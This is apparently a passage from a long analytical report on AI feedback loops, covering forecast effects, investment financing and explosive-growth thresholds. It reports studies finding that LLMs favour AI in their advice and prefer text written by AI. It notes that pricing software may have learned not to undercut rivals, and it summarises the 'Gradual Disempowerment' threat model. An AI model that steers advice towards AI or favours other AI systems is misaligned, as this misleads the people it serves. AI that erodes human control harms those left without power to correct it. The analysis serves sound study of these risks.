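The tariff case offers least support for the return condition, which would require the AI that companies built because of these decisions to influence later decisions in AI's favour. Apricitas suggests another explanation for the exemptions, that the White House did not want to damage a boom the economy had come to depend on. Computers and software contributed about 0.7 percentage points of the 3.8 per cent annualised growth in the second quarter of 2025. If Apricitas is right, there may well be a feedback loop, but it works through the size of the AI industry and would operate even if no official ever used a chatbot. The policy has also changed since. USTR lists an order of 20 February 2026, "Ending Certain Tariff Actions", among the measures under the emergency-powers law that Trump had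 used for the April tariffs.

At most, the tariffs would be a single case of AI advice influencing policy, which then changed the price of hardware. There is no proof that the advice played a part, and the net effect could have either helped or hindered AI.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast can increase the use of AI without recommending it. If a widely trusted model predicts that AI will do most bookkeeping within five years, students may avoid accountancy, and firms that expect a shortage of bookkeepers may buy AI. Both responses would help make the prediction come true.

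Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of influence stabilises. They consider an organisation that trains a model, uses it, collects new data from a world that has reacted to it, and trains again. Each new version is the best fit to the data that the previous version helped to create. Retraining stops changing the model only at a "stable point", where the model is already the best fit to the data that its use produces.

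Whether repeated retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss function, which scores the model's errors, supplies the other two. One, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting. The other, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. (These letters have nothing to do with those in the tariff formula.) As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the result, retraining converges to a single stable point if

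ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, the most common loss for predicting a number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below one.

Suppose a model forecasts what share of companies will use AI next year. Companies read the forecast and don't want to fall behind, so the true share is 20 per cent plus some fraction of the forecast. The first forecast is 20 per cent, and each year the forecaster retrains the model on the latest outcome.

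| Year | Forecast if the influence is 0.5 | Forecast if the influence is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 35% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 92.8% |
| Later | settles at 40% | reaches the limit of 100% |

In the middle column, the gap to 40 per cent halves every year. This is the same geometric series as before, in which a gain of 0.5 doubles the original 20 per cent. With an influence of 1.1, the forecasts rise by more each time until every company has been persuaded.

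Real outcomes rarely depend wholly on a forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to cases where some of the data would look the same whatever the model predicted. If at least a fifth of the data does not respond to the forecasts, the factor in the right-hand column falls from 1.1 to 0.88 or lower, and the forecasts settle. Companies that ignore forecasts about AI, or that cannot use AI, can therefore turn a loop that runs away into one that fades.

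In the example, the stable forecast is that 40 per cent of companies will use AI, and 40 per cent do, so the forecaster has a perfect record. Yet without the forecast's influence, the share would have been 20 per cent. A good track record therefore doesn't show whether forecasts only predict the outcome or also help cause it, and an organisation that checks only for accuracy will not notice the feedback loop.

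The theorem guarantees that retraining will settle if the influence is weak enough, but it doesn't prove a runaway if the influence is stronger. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss lacks the required curvature, retraining may fail to settle even when the sensitivity, ε, is tiny. For forecasts about AI, ε is unknown. One way to estimate it would be to show randomly chosen companies different forecasts and measure how much their plans change.

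### Do AI systems recommend AI?

If AI advisers favoured AI over equally good alternatives, ordinary requests for advice could push up its use without anyone planning it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such a tendency in 11 models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of system behind chatbots.)

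Trabelsi and colleagues began with 100 requests for advice on investments, courses of study, careers and start-ups. Each asked for a ranked list of five options, and none mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and, when it did, was usually at the top. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, 61 per cent of those about careers and 41 per cent of those about investments. They call this prominence rather than bias because there is no agreed figure for how often AI should appear. The requests asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", and another research team has found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often, so someone who asks for a secure career near home may get quite different answers.

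Two further experiments compared the models' estimates with official records. In the first, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 jobs in US government files, half of them AI jobs and half closely matched jobs outside AI. On average, the estimates were 11 per cent too high for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent too high for the others. Trabelsi and colleagues then swapped the job titles within 495 pairs, keeping the location, industry and other details the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 per cent more.

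In the last experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a university programme would award in a given year. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates were 28 per cent more favourable for AI programmes than for similar programmes in other computing subjects. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both experiments. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than 11 independent confirmations would be, because the models are not independent of one another.

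Other research mostly supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa in which LLMs expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence. They also cite Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), who compared how models treat algorithms and human experts and described the models' biases as "inconsistent".

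These experiments measure what models recommend, but a decision loop begins only when someone acts on a recommendation. A student who already planned to study machine learning gets the same list as one who had never considered it, so the list alone doesn't show whether it influenced a decision. Trabelsi and colleagues leave it to future research whether the bias changes users' decisions. If it does, wider deployment would follow fairly easily, since more students of AI and more money in AI companies would probably mean more AI. They also suggest that models learn their enthusiasm for AI from public discussion, and that text written by models then becomes part of the discussion from which later models learn. That would close the loop, but they offer it as a possible explanation and did not test it.

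### AI that prefers AI's work

AI's influence is easier to explain when an AI system makes the choice itself. In *AI-AI Bias*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had LLMs choose between items such as consumer products and academic papers. For each pair, a person wrote one description and an LLM wrote the other. The models tended to pick the item the LLM had described. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents with the power to make economic choices might discriminate against people in general.

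The models may prefer the LLM's descriptions partly because they are better written, and a buyer who chooses a clearly described product is not necessarily biased. When Laurito and colleagues gave a small group of people the same kind of choice, the people favoured the LLM's descriptions less than the models did. This suggests that quality doesn't fully explain the preference, though people and models might also disagree about what good writing is. The tests included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

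Suppose two sellers compete on a website where AI agents do the shopping, and the agents choose an LLM's description over a person's 70 per cent of the time. The first seller to use an LLM gets 70 per cent of the sales. The other seller then has good reason to use one too, and sales return to half each. The agents' choices would have increased the use of AI, which meets the deployment condition. But the incentive ends when both sellers have adopted LLMs, because neither description is then at a disadvantage. Such a loop could spread AI quickly through a market and then stop, as in the S-shaped curve of a reinforcing loop that reaches a limit. Laurito and colleagues tested which descriptions the agents chose, but not how sellers would respond.

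### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where software that sets prices automatically became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often or to respond faster to its rivals.

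Profit margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, margins stayed about the same if one adopted the software and rose if both did. One explanation is that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, so drivers paid more even though no one at either station needed to agree on a price.

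People often assume that competition spreads AI because those who adopt it take business from those who don't. The petrol stations suggest a different incentive. A station that adopted alone gained nothing on its margin, but the software became worth more once the station across the road had it as well. Each adoption therefore gave the neighbour a reason to follow, which is the direction that the return condition requires. (Margins are only part of profit, so a lone adopter may have gained in sales.)

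The study establishes influence about as well as any evidence from a real market does, since the software set prices and margins changed. It provides much less evidence of return, because Assad and colleagues estimated how adoption affected margins, not whether one station's adoption caused the next. The owners of large petrol brands could instead have chosen the software for many stations at once. Higher margins also didn't make the software more capable, so if there was a loop, it only spread an existing product through a market.

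### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching version of the decision loop concerns whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, even if no AI system seizes power and AI never makes a sudden leap in ability.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. AI that can do the work more cheaply weakens that need. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions then has higher costs and reacts more slowly than rivals that let AI decide, so it either does the same or loses business to them. Governments face similar pressure from other governments.

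As people matter less to production, they have less money and bargaining power, so they are less able to obtain laws that would protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others in this way. Each step can look sensible to the person who takes it, even if almost everyone would reject the final result. The researchers conclude that the erosion of human influence could become an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would require international coordination, regulation and much more research.

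If this is right, it meets all three conditions. AI makes decisions that people would have made differently, the institutions that rely on it prosper and use more of it, and the people who might have reversed the trend have less power to do so. But this is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, so it does not provide a value for the loop gain. If the gain were 0.3, delegation to AI would increase somewhat and then level off.

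*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, examines this scenario together with another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. They depend heavily on that assumption. If progress stalled when AI could do half of a government's work, the government would still need people for the other half. Those people could bargain, and they might even have more leverage than before because their work would be a bottleneck.

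Another objection is that an AI system that faithfully serves its user would warn the user about all this. A voter could ask which policies would protect ordinary people's influence, and a shareholder could ask whether the company is giving up too much control. But good advice is not enough when the problem is competition. A manager may know that everyone would be better off if all companies kept people in charge, and still be unable to keep them in charge if competitors don't.

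Societies have dealt with problems like that before. Factories that employed children had lower costs, and governments removed that advantage by banning child labour. Kulveit and colleagues accept that regulation could help, but they worry that governments will depend less on their citizens just when citizens need them to act, and that a country with strict rules may fall behind one without them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will use their political power to set limits while they still have enough of it.

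People who hand decisions to AI still have control if they can take those decisions back. For example, a bank that lets AI approve its loans could return to human loan officers as long as it can afford to. The cost of switching back will probably rise as experienced staff leave and rival banks cut their rates. The bank could measure that cost by having people make the decisions for one month each year.

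## Does the money that AI attracts build more AI?

In the investment loop, an AI company sells a service and spends the money on computing power, which it uses to make a better model. This loop doesn't depend on AI advising anyone. By late 2026, four technology companies were spending more than $2 billion a day on data centres and other equipment. But AI's customers were paying for only part of it. Much of the rest came from the profits of older businesses, and from investors and lenders who expected AI to earn far more later.

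### From better models to revenue

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that the first link can be strong. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which summarises the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Revenue in the third quarter alone was about $17 billion. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

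OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, and then stalled. Its annualised revenue (or "run rate"), roughly what it would earn in a year at its current pace, was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report. That was about the same as two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

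In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had cited unnamed sources for a much higher figure, annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. The lower figure is more believable. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended the third quarter at close to $50 billion, and four times that quarter's revenue is only $40 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the run rate blank in its October filing, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. The companies have counted revenue differently, so the gap between them is approximate.

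OpenAI's autumn sales also give some idea of how revenue responds to capability. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. Customers seem to pay more for a better model. But they compare each model with its rivals, so an improvement can raise one firm's revenue without raising the industry's total. If a bank moves a $1 million contract from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI can buy more chips and Anthropic fewer. Revenue can therefore be much more elastic to capability for one firm than for the whole industry. Switching cannot explain most of the growth in 2026, because both companies' revenue rose steeply.

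### Who pays for the chips?

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) do most of the building. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their combined capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending is for other purposes.

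Customers and investors can both fund the loop. When customers fund it, it grows as fast as sales do. Investors can make it grow much faster for a while, but it stops if they change their minds.

Anthropic is close to funding the loop from sales to its customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss as $567 million, so sales covered about 97 per cent of operating costs. The filing's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of how far sales cover costs, because $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of notes and other securities, with no cash leaving the company. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so its customers covered a little under half of its operating costs.

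Both percentages are averages over everything a company sells and spends, so neither measures the loop gain, which depends on how much revenue an *extra* dollar of computing power brings in. A company could cover all its costs and still earn almost nothing from its next data centre.

The four large companies spent $496.7 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report. Customers paid for this investment, but a large share of them were buying advertisements, groceries or ordinary cloud storage. The companies can therefore afford to bet on AI, but these figures don't establish that AI already earns enough to pay for itself.

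The companies are also running out of spare cash. Over the same nine months, their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $144.3 billion in 2025 to $1.3 billion in 2026. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year before.

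Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Meta planned to raise $97.5 billion by selling shares, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

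OpenAI has the largest gap between what it earns and what it has promised to spend. Its computing commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its run rate in November. It can cover some of the total with the more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, but most must come from future customers or investors.

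AI companies have to order computing power before they know how much of it they will sell. technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining why he can't buy $1 trillion of computing power for 2027 even though revenue might keep growing tenfold a year. If it grew only fivefold, he says, the company would go bankrupt. For example, if a company with $70 billion of revenue orders $700 billion of computing power in the hope of growing tenfold but grows only fivefold, its $350 billion of revenue will cover half the bill.

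### When a chip maker funds its own customer

In supplier financing, the seller helps fund the customer's purchase. Broadcom, which develops AI chips with Google, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of computing capacity on those chips, and the loan could finance about a third of it. The debt could be converted into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom may bring in another lender to provide the money.

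Suppose Broadcom lends Anthropic $10 billion, and Anthropic spends it on Broadcom's chips. Broadcom's reported sales and the apparent demand for AI chips both rise by $10 billion, although Anthropic's customers aren't paying any more than before. If the chips earn enough to repay the loan, it has only sped up a feedback loop that works. If they don't, Broadcom has exchanged its chips for a debt that Anthropic can't repay.

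Several of AI's largest suppliers also own shares in their customers. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's top shareholders and sell it cloud computing. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest a combined $4 billion in Meta's share sale, but Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026) notes that Meta had agreed to buy about $110 billion of equipment from them.

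| Customer | Supplier | Supplier's funding | Customer's planned purchases | Funding as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broadcom | Loan of up to $42 billion | $125.2 billion | 34% |
| Anthropic | Google | Investment of up to $40 billion | About $114.5 billion | 35% |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Investment of about $33 billion, including $20 billion still to come | At least $110 billion | 30% |
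| Meta | Nvidia and AMD | Investment of $4 billion | About $110 billion | 4% |

Critics call all of these deals circular, but the sums differ too much for one verdict. Meta could buy the same chips if Nvidia and AMD withdrew their $4 billion. Anthropic would have to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere. (The shares are rough, since the purchases run over different periods and Anthropic can spend an investor's money on other things.)

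A supplier can also help by taking on risk. In October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a new company that will borrow up to $63 billion, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the borrower must repay first, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom guarantees the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior debt, so the banks are relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

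### How the loop could run backwards

If Anthropic stopped paying for the lease and the equipment could be resold for only $25 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders up to $18.5 billion, assuming its guarantee works as a simple top-up. The payment would probably come at a bad time for Broadcom, because weak demand for AI would lower both the price of used chips and Broadcom's sales of new ones. Anthropic is also expected to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. The credit-rating agency Moody's calls Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warns that the risk will rise if it does several such deals in quick succession.

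Under the terms of Anthropic's lease, a missed payment could turn a small shortfall into a large one. Anthropic warns investors that some defaults would make a substantial part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion loan to cover them.

A weaker version of this reversal may have begun in late 2026. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that news of OpenAI's stalled revenue contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2 per cent in a day and Japan's fell 2.7 per cent. When a company's share price falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount for chips. OpenAI had already settled for a smaller funding round than it first planned and a lower valuation than it had sought, $1.25 trillion. In October, Elon Musk warned that more than 200 smaller data-centre companies might run short of funds because lenders had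 become wary of businesses with little revenue outside AI, according to Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*.

Investors had become choosier about which AI companies to fund, but that fell well short of the loop reversing. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and in early December its shares were trading 45 per cent above their listing price. NDTV Profit also cautions that OpenAI's missed target doesn't establish that anyone is ordering fewer chips.

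### From money to working computers

UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected capital spending of $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, because some of the cloud capacity it had ordered from other companies arrived late. Microsoft had the money to spend more. Delays like this lengthen the loop's generation time, but they don't necessarily weaken the loop if the capacity is still useful when it arrives.

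Shortages weaken the link between spending and computing power by raising prices. If companies spend 80 per cent more on computing power and its price rises by 20 per cent, they get only 50 per cent more of it. This could easily happen with memory chips, because AI processors need very fast memory close by, only a few companies can make it, and a new factory takes years to build. Until one opens, much of any extra spending goes into higher prices for memory, and the elasticity of computing power to money falls.

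Plans for new capacity are still very ambitious. Oracle intends to add 7 gigawatts of data centres, which would roughly triple its total to more than 10 gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year. Broadcom projects that its revenue from AI chips will double from about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year to $230 billion in the next. These are the companies' own plans and projections, so they are evidence of orders and intentions, not of machines already running.

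Electricity may be harder to buy quickly than chips. By UDN's rule of thumb, a gigawatt supplies about 750,000 American homes, so Oracle's 10 gigawatts would supply about 7.5 million. Power stations and transmission lines often take years to plan and build, and chips can't train AI without power. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future computing power.

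Governments can also stop companies from turning money into chips. US export rules ban sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, though these companies can still use such chips remotely, according to LaC News24. So a Chinese AI company with plenty of revenue may be able to rent computing power abroad but not build it at home. Tariffs could have a similar effect in the US if the government ended the exemption for data centres. A data centre would still contribute to its owner's investment loop if it were moved abroad to avoid the tariffs, but not if it were cancelled.

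AI companies might also decide to slow down. Anthropic warns in its filing that using AI to speed up its research could make its models advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) notes that Amodei has called for slower development of advanced models, even as his company raises money to build them.

### From computing power to better models

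In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an AI system's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700, by one measure. Some of the improvement in models would therefore have happened even if companies had bought no more chips. But the effects of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate, because progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing computing power.

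An AI company also needs new chips to answer its customers' requests, and when demand is high it may use most of its new capacity for that rather than for building better models. This spending brings in revenue without making the next model more capable. technologik points out that serving customers can still help, since real use generates data for improving models and exposes their weaknesses. The companies could measure how much a given share of capacity adds to capability, but it can't be determined from revenue figures alone.

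### A strong loop in a small part of the economy

OpenAI's run rate and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue add up to about $118 billion a year, which is about 0.4 per cent of the little over $30 trillion the US economy produces annually. If both companies doubled their sales in a year, US growth that year would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, even if every extra dollar were new American production. The true addition would be smaller, because the companies sell abroad and some customers would cut other spending to pay them.

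Investment in AI has a larger effect for now. Apricitas estimates that computers and software accounted for nearly a fifth of US growth in the second quarter of 2025. Estimates like this normally count all investment, wherever the equipment was made. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside a country, so statisticians subtract imports separately. If a US company buys an imported server for $1 million, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change.

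Imports reduce the amount that spending on data centres adds directly to US output. About $62 of every $100 spent on a data centre goes on imported computing equipment, according to the figures behind the trade association's tariff calculation. The four large technology companies spent $239 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, an increase equal to about 1 per cent of US output over the period. If all of the increase had gone into US data centres with that share of imports, it would have directly added about 0.4 per cent to output. This estimate is rough because it leaves out other companies, such as Oracle and SpaceX, but includes spending abroad and on things other than AI.

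The boost also lasts only as long as spending keeps rising. If the four companies spent $730 billion in 2026 and the same again in 2027, they would still be building many data centres, but their investment would add nothing to growth in 2027. AI can have a lasting effect on growth only if the people and companies that use it keep producing more with it.

AI use is already widespread among large companies, but it can be light. More than half of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. That is about the cost of one employee, so a company could spend that much without changing much about how it works. But some customers use AI much more heavily. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Among consumers, about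 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it.

Spending on AI doesn't guarantee more output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Suppose a product takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of other work. If AI halves the coding time, the product takes 80 hours instead of 100, so a team can release 25 per cent more products in the same time. An AI company gets paid for the coding whether or not anyone releases the result, so its revenue can keep funding more AI even if total output rises little.

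Cunningham and colleagues' economy-wide version of the loop needs that missing step. In their version, AI raises total output, which pays for more computing power and data. A single firm can grow before total output rises by taking a larger share of what customers and investors already spend.

technologik considers whether an economy of AI agents could get around slow human customers. Someone tells an AI system to cure Alzheimer's disease. It pays a second system for a data centre, which pays a third for copper and steel, which pays a fourth for a power plant. Nobody has to buy a finished product for this activity to continue for some time. But the agents still need land, permits and evidence that the cure works in people, and technologik expects such constraints to rule out a sudden takeoff.

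### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Spending on AI cannot grow much faster than the economy for ever, because it is part of the economy. If the four companies' capital spending grew by 80 per cent a year from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach about $7.7 trillion in four years and exceed present US output in a little over six. Growth of 60 per cent a year, close to what Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 implies if it covers the same companies, would delay that only to about eight years.

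It would have to slow long before then. People also spend money on food, housing and health care, and workers and materials that go into data centres can't be used for anything else. The companies could raise money worldwide, but the world economy is about four times the size of the American one, so at 80 per cent growth this would give them less than three extra years.

Computing power could keep growing quickly even if spending grows more slowly, because newer chips tend to do more work for the same price. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year and spending grows by 80 per cent, computing power multiplies by 1.8 × 1.3, or about 2.3, a year. If spending grows by only 5 per cent, it multiplies by about 1.4. That would still be fast compared with most industries, but a sharp slowdown for companies used to more than doubling their computing power every year.

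Faster economic growth would raise this ceiling. If AI made the economy grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 3 per cent, spending on computing power could also grow by 20 per cent a year without taking a larger share of output.

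## How much automation would make economic growth explode?

For most of history, higher output led to more people. A better harvest kept more children alive, and when they grew up they farmed more land and invented better tools, which raised output again. In rich countries that loop has broken, because people no longer have more children as they get richer. Higher output still pays for more machines, but most machines need people to work with them.

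Suppose a country doubles its machines and buildings while its workforce stays the same. If labour earns 60 per cent of income and capital 40, the standard formula for production (the Cobb-Douglas function) implies that output rises by only 32 per cent, since 2 to the power of 0.4 is about 1.32. The country can then afford 32 per cent more new machines each year, but twice as many wear out. Eventually all its investment goes on replacements, so lasting growth must come from new ideas or more workers.

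If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $40 of output a year, people invest a fifth of that output, and $5 worth of machines wears out. The stock grows from $100 to $103, so output grows by 3 per cent a year with no extra workers. If inventors then make each machine twice as productive, the stock grows by 11 per cent a year, and another doubling takes that to 27 per cent. Steady technical progress would therefore make growth faster and faster, whereas today it accompanies roughly steady growth.

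### AI that makes goods and AI that makes ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) call this kind of growth a Type I explosion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides by Charles Jones (2025) drawn partly from that paper, describes two roles for AI in a growth model, producing goods and producing ideas. In the example above, machines produce only goods. If they also do the research, higher output funds more research, which raises output again. Output could then reach infinity at a finite date (a Type II explosion), as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

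In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise the 2019 result as showing that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but they caution that bottlenecks may limit automation's effect on growth. The 2025 version of Trammell and Korinek's review adds that automating research alone may not transform growth, although it would speed up a transformation that automated production had started.

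Full automation is a demanding condition. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask how much partial automation would be enough. They find that surprisingly little can be enough, because several feedback loops add together.

### How the loops add together

The model has three kinds of research: software research, hardware research (better chips) and general research, which covers technology in the rest of the economy. In each, progress becomes harder as technology advances. The number β measures how much harder. It is the percentage by which research effort has to grow for the technology to improve by 1 per cent. A β of 2 means that researchers must double their effort twice to double the technology once. (Forethought's *r* is the same number upside down, 1/β.)

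Progress in one kind of research also helps the others. The amount of work AI can do depends on how many chips it has, how good each chip is, and how efficiently the software uses them. A company that doubles its number of chips, triples the speed of each, and halves the computing its software needs for each task gets 12 times as much AI labour. That labour can work on anything AI can do, so better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research.

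In the last part of the model, AI raises output by helping to produce ordinary goods and services, and the higher output provides money for more chips and more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which is aimed at general readers, that abundant AI could boost both production and technology outside AI.

Growth explodes if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

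| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| fY | Share of the work in producing goods and services that AI takes over from people | Varies |
| fS, fH, fA | The same share in software, hardware and general research | Varies |
| βS | Growth in effort needed for 1 per cent better software | 1 |
| βH | The same for hardware | 0.2 |
| βA | The same for general technology | 3.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.4 |
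| 1 − α | Labour's share of income | 0.6 |

The shares count only work that people do now. Looms, tractors and other existing machines are already part of capital, so the past two centuries of automation don't bring an economy closer to the threshold.

The condition is easier to understand if you trace a small increase through the feedback loops. Suppose AI does 10 per cent of the work in all four activities, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1 per cent.

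- In production, this is as good as 0.1 per cent more workers. Once companies have added buildings and equipment in proportion, output is 0.1 per cent higher, and so is spending on chips.
- In software research, effort rises by 0.1 per cent. With βS at 1, software eventually becomes 0.1 per cent better.
- In hardware research, effort also rises by 0.1 per cent, but with βH at 0.2, chips become 0.5 per cent better.
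- In general research, the same extra effort improves technology by only 0.03 per cent. Higher output then pays for more equipment, which is why the formula divides by labour's share, and output ends up about 0.05 per cent higher.

Together, the four effects raise the supply of AI labour by about 0.75 per cent. This is less than the original 1 per cent increase, so the effect shrinks with each round of the loop. If AI did 14 per cent of the work in each activity instead of 10, the original 1 per cent would lead to a further increase of nearly 1.06 per cent. Because this gain is a ratio of percentage increases, a value above one means that growth speeds up, as in the test that Cunningham and colleagues use.

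### Thresholds of 13, 17 and 20 per cent

If the share of automation, *f*, is the same everywhere, the condition becomes *f* × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) > 1. The sum in brackets is 7.54, so *f* must exceed 1/7.54, or about 13 per cent. The same method gives thresholds for when only some activities are automated.

| Where AI takes over work | Sum of the terms at full automation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
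| Everywhere equally | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | Borderline at 100% |
| Production only | 1 | Borderline at 100% |
| General research only | 0.54 | Cannot be reached |

Full automation of production alone reaches only the borderline because machines that copy themselves without improving produce growth at a constant rate, like the 3 per cent in the earlier example. The last row fits Trammell and Korinek's warning about automating research alone. Even if AI did all general research, it could not keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

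Hardware research accounts for 5 of the 7.54. A βH of 0.2 means that doubling research effort doubles chip quality five times, a 32-fold improvement. Few human activities have ever had returns this high, and the 13 per cent threshold depends on chip research continuing to have them.

Observers could also easily misjudge whether a laboratory has reached these thresholds. If AI writes half the code for an experiment, it has done much less than half of the research. People may still choose the question, notice that a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this standard calculation almost instantly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

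### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years. With the values used here, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33.

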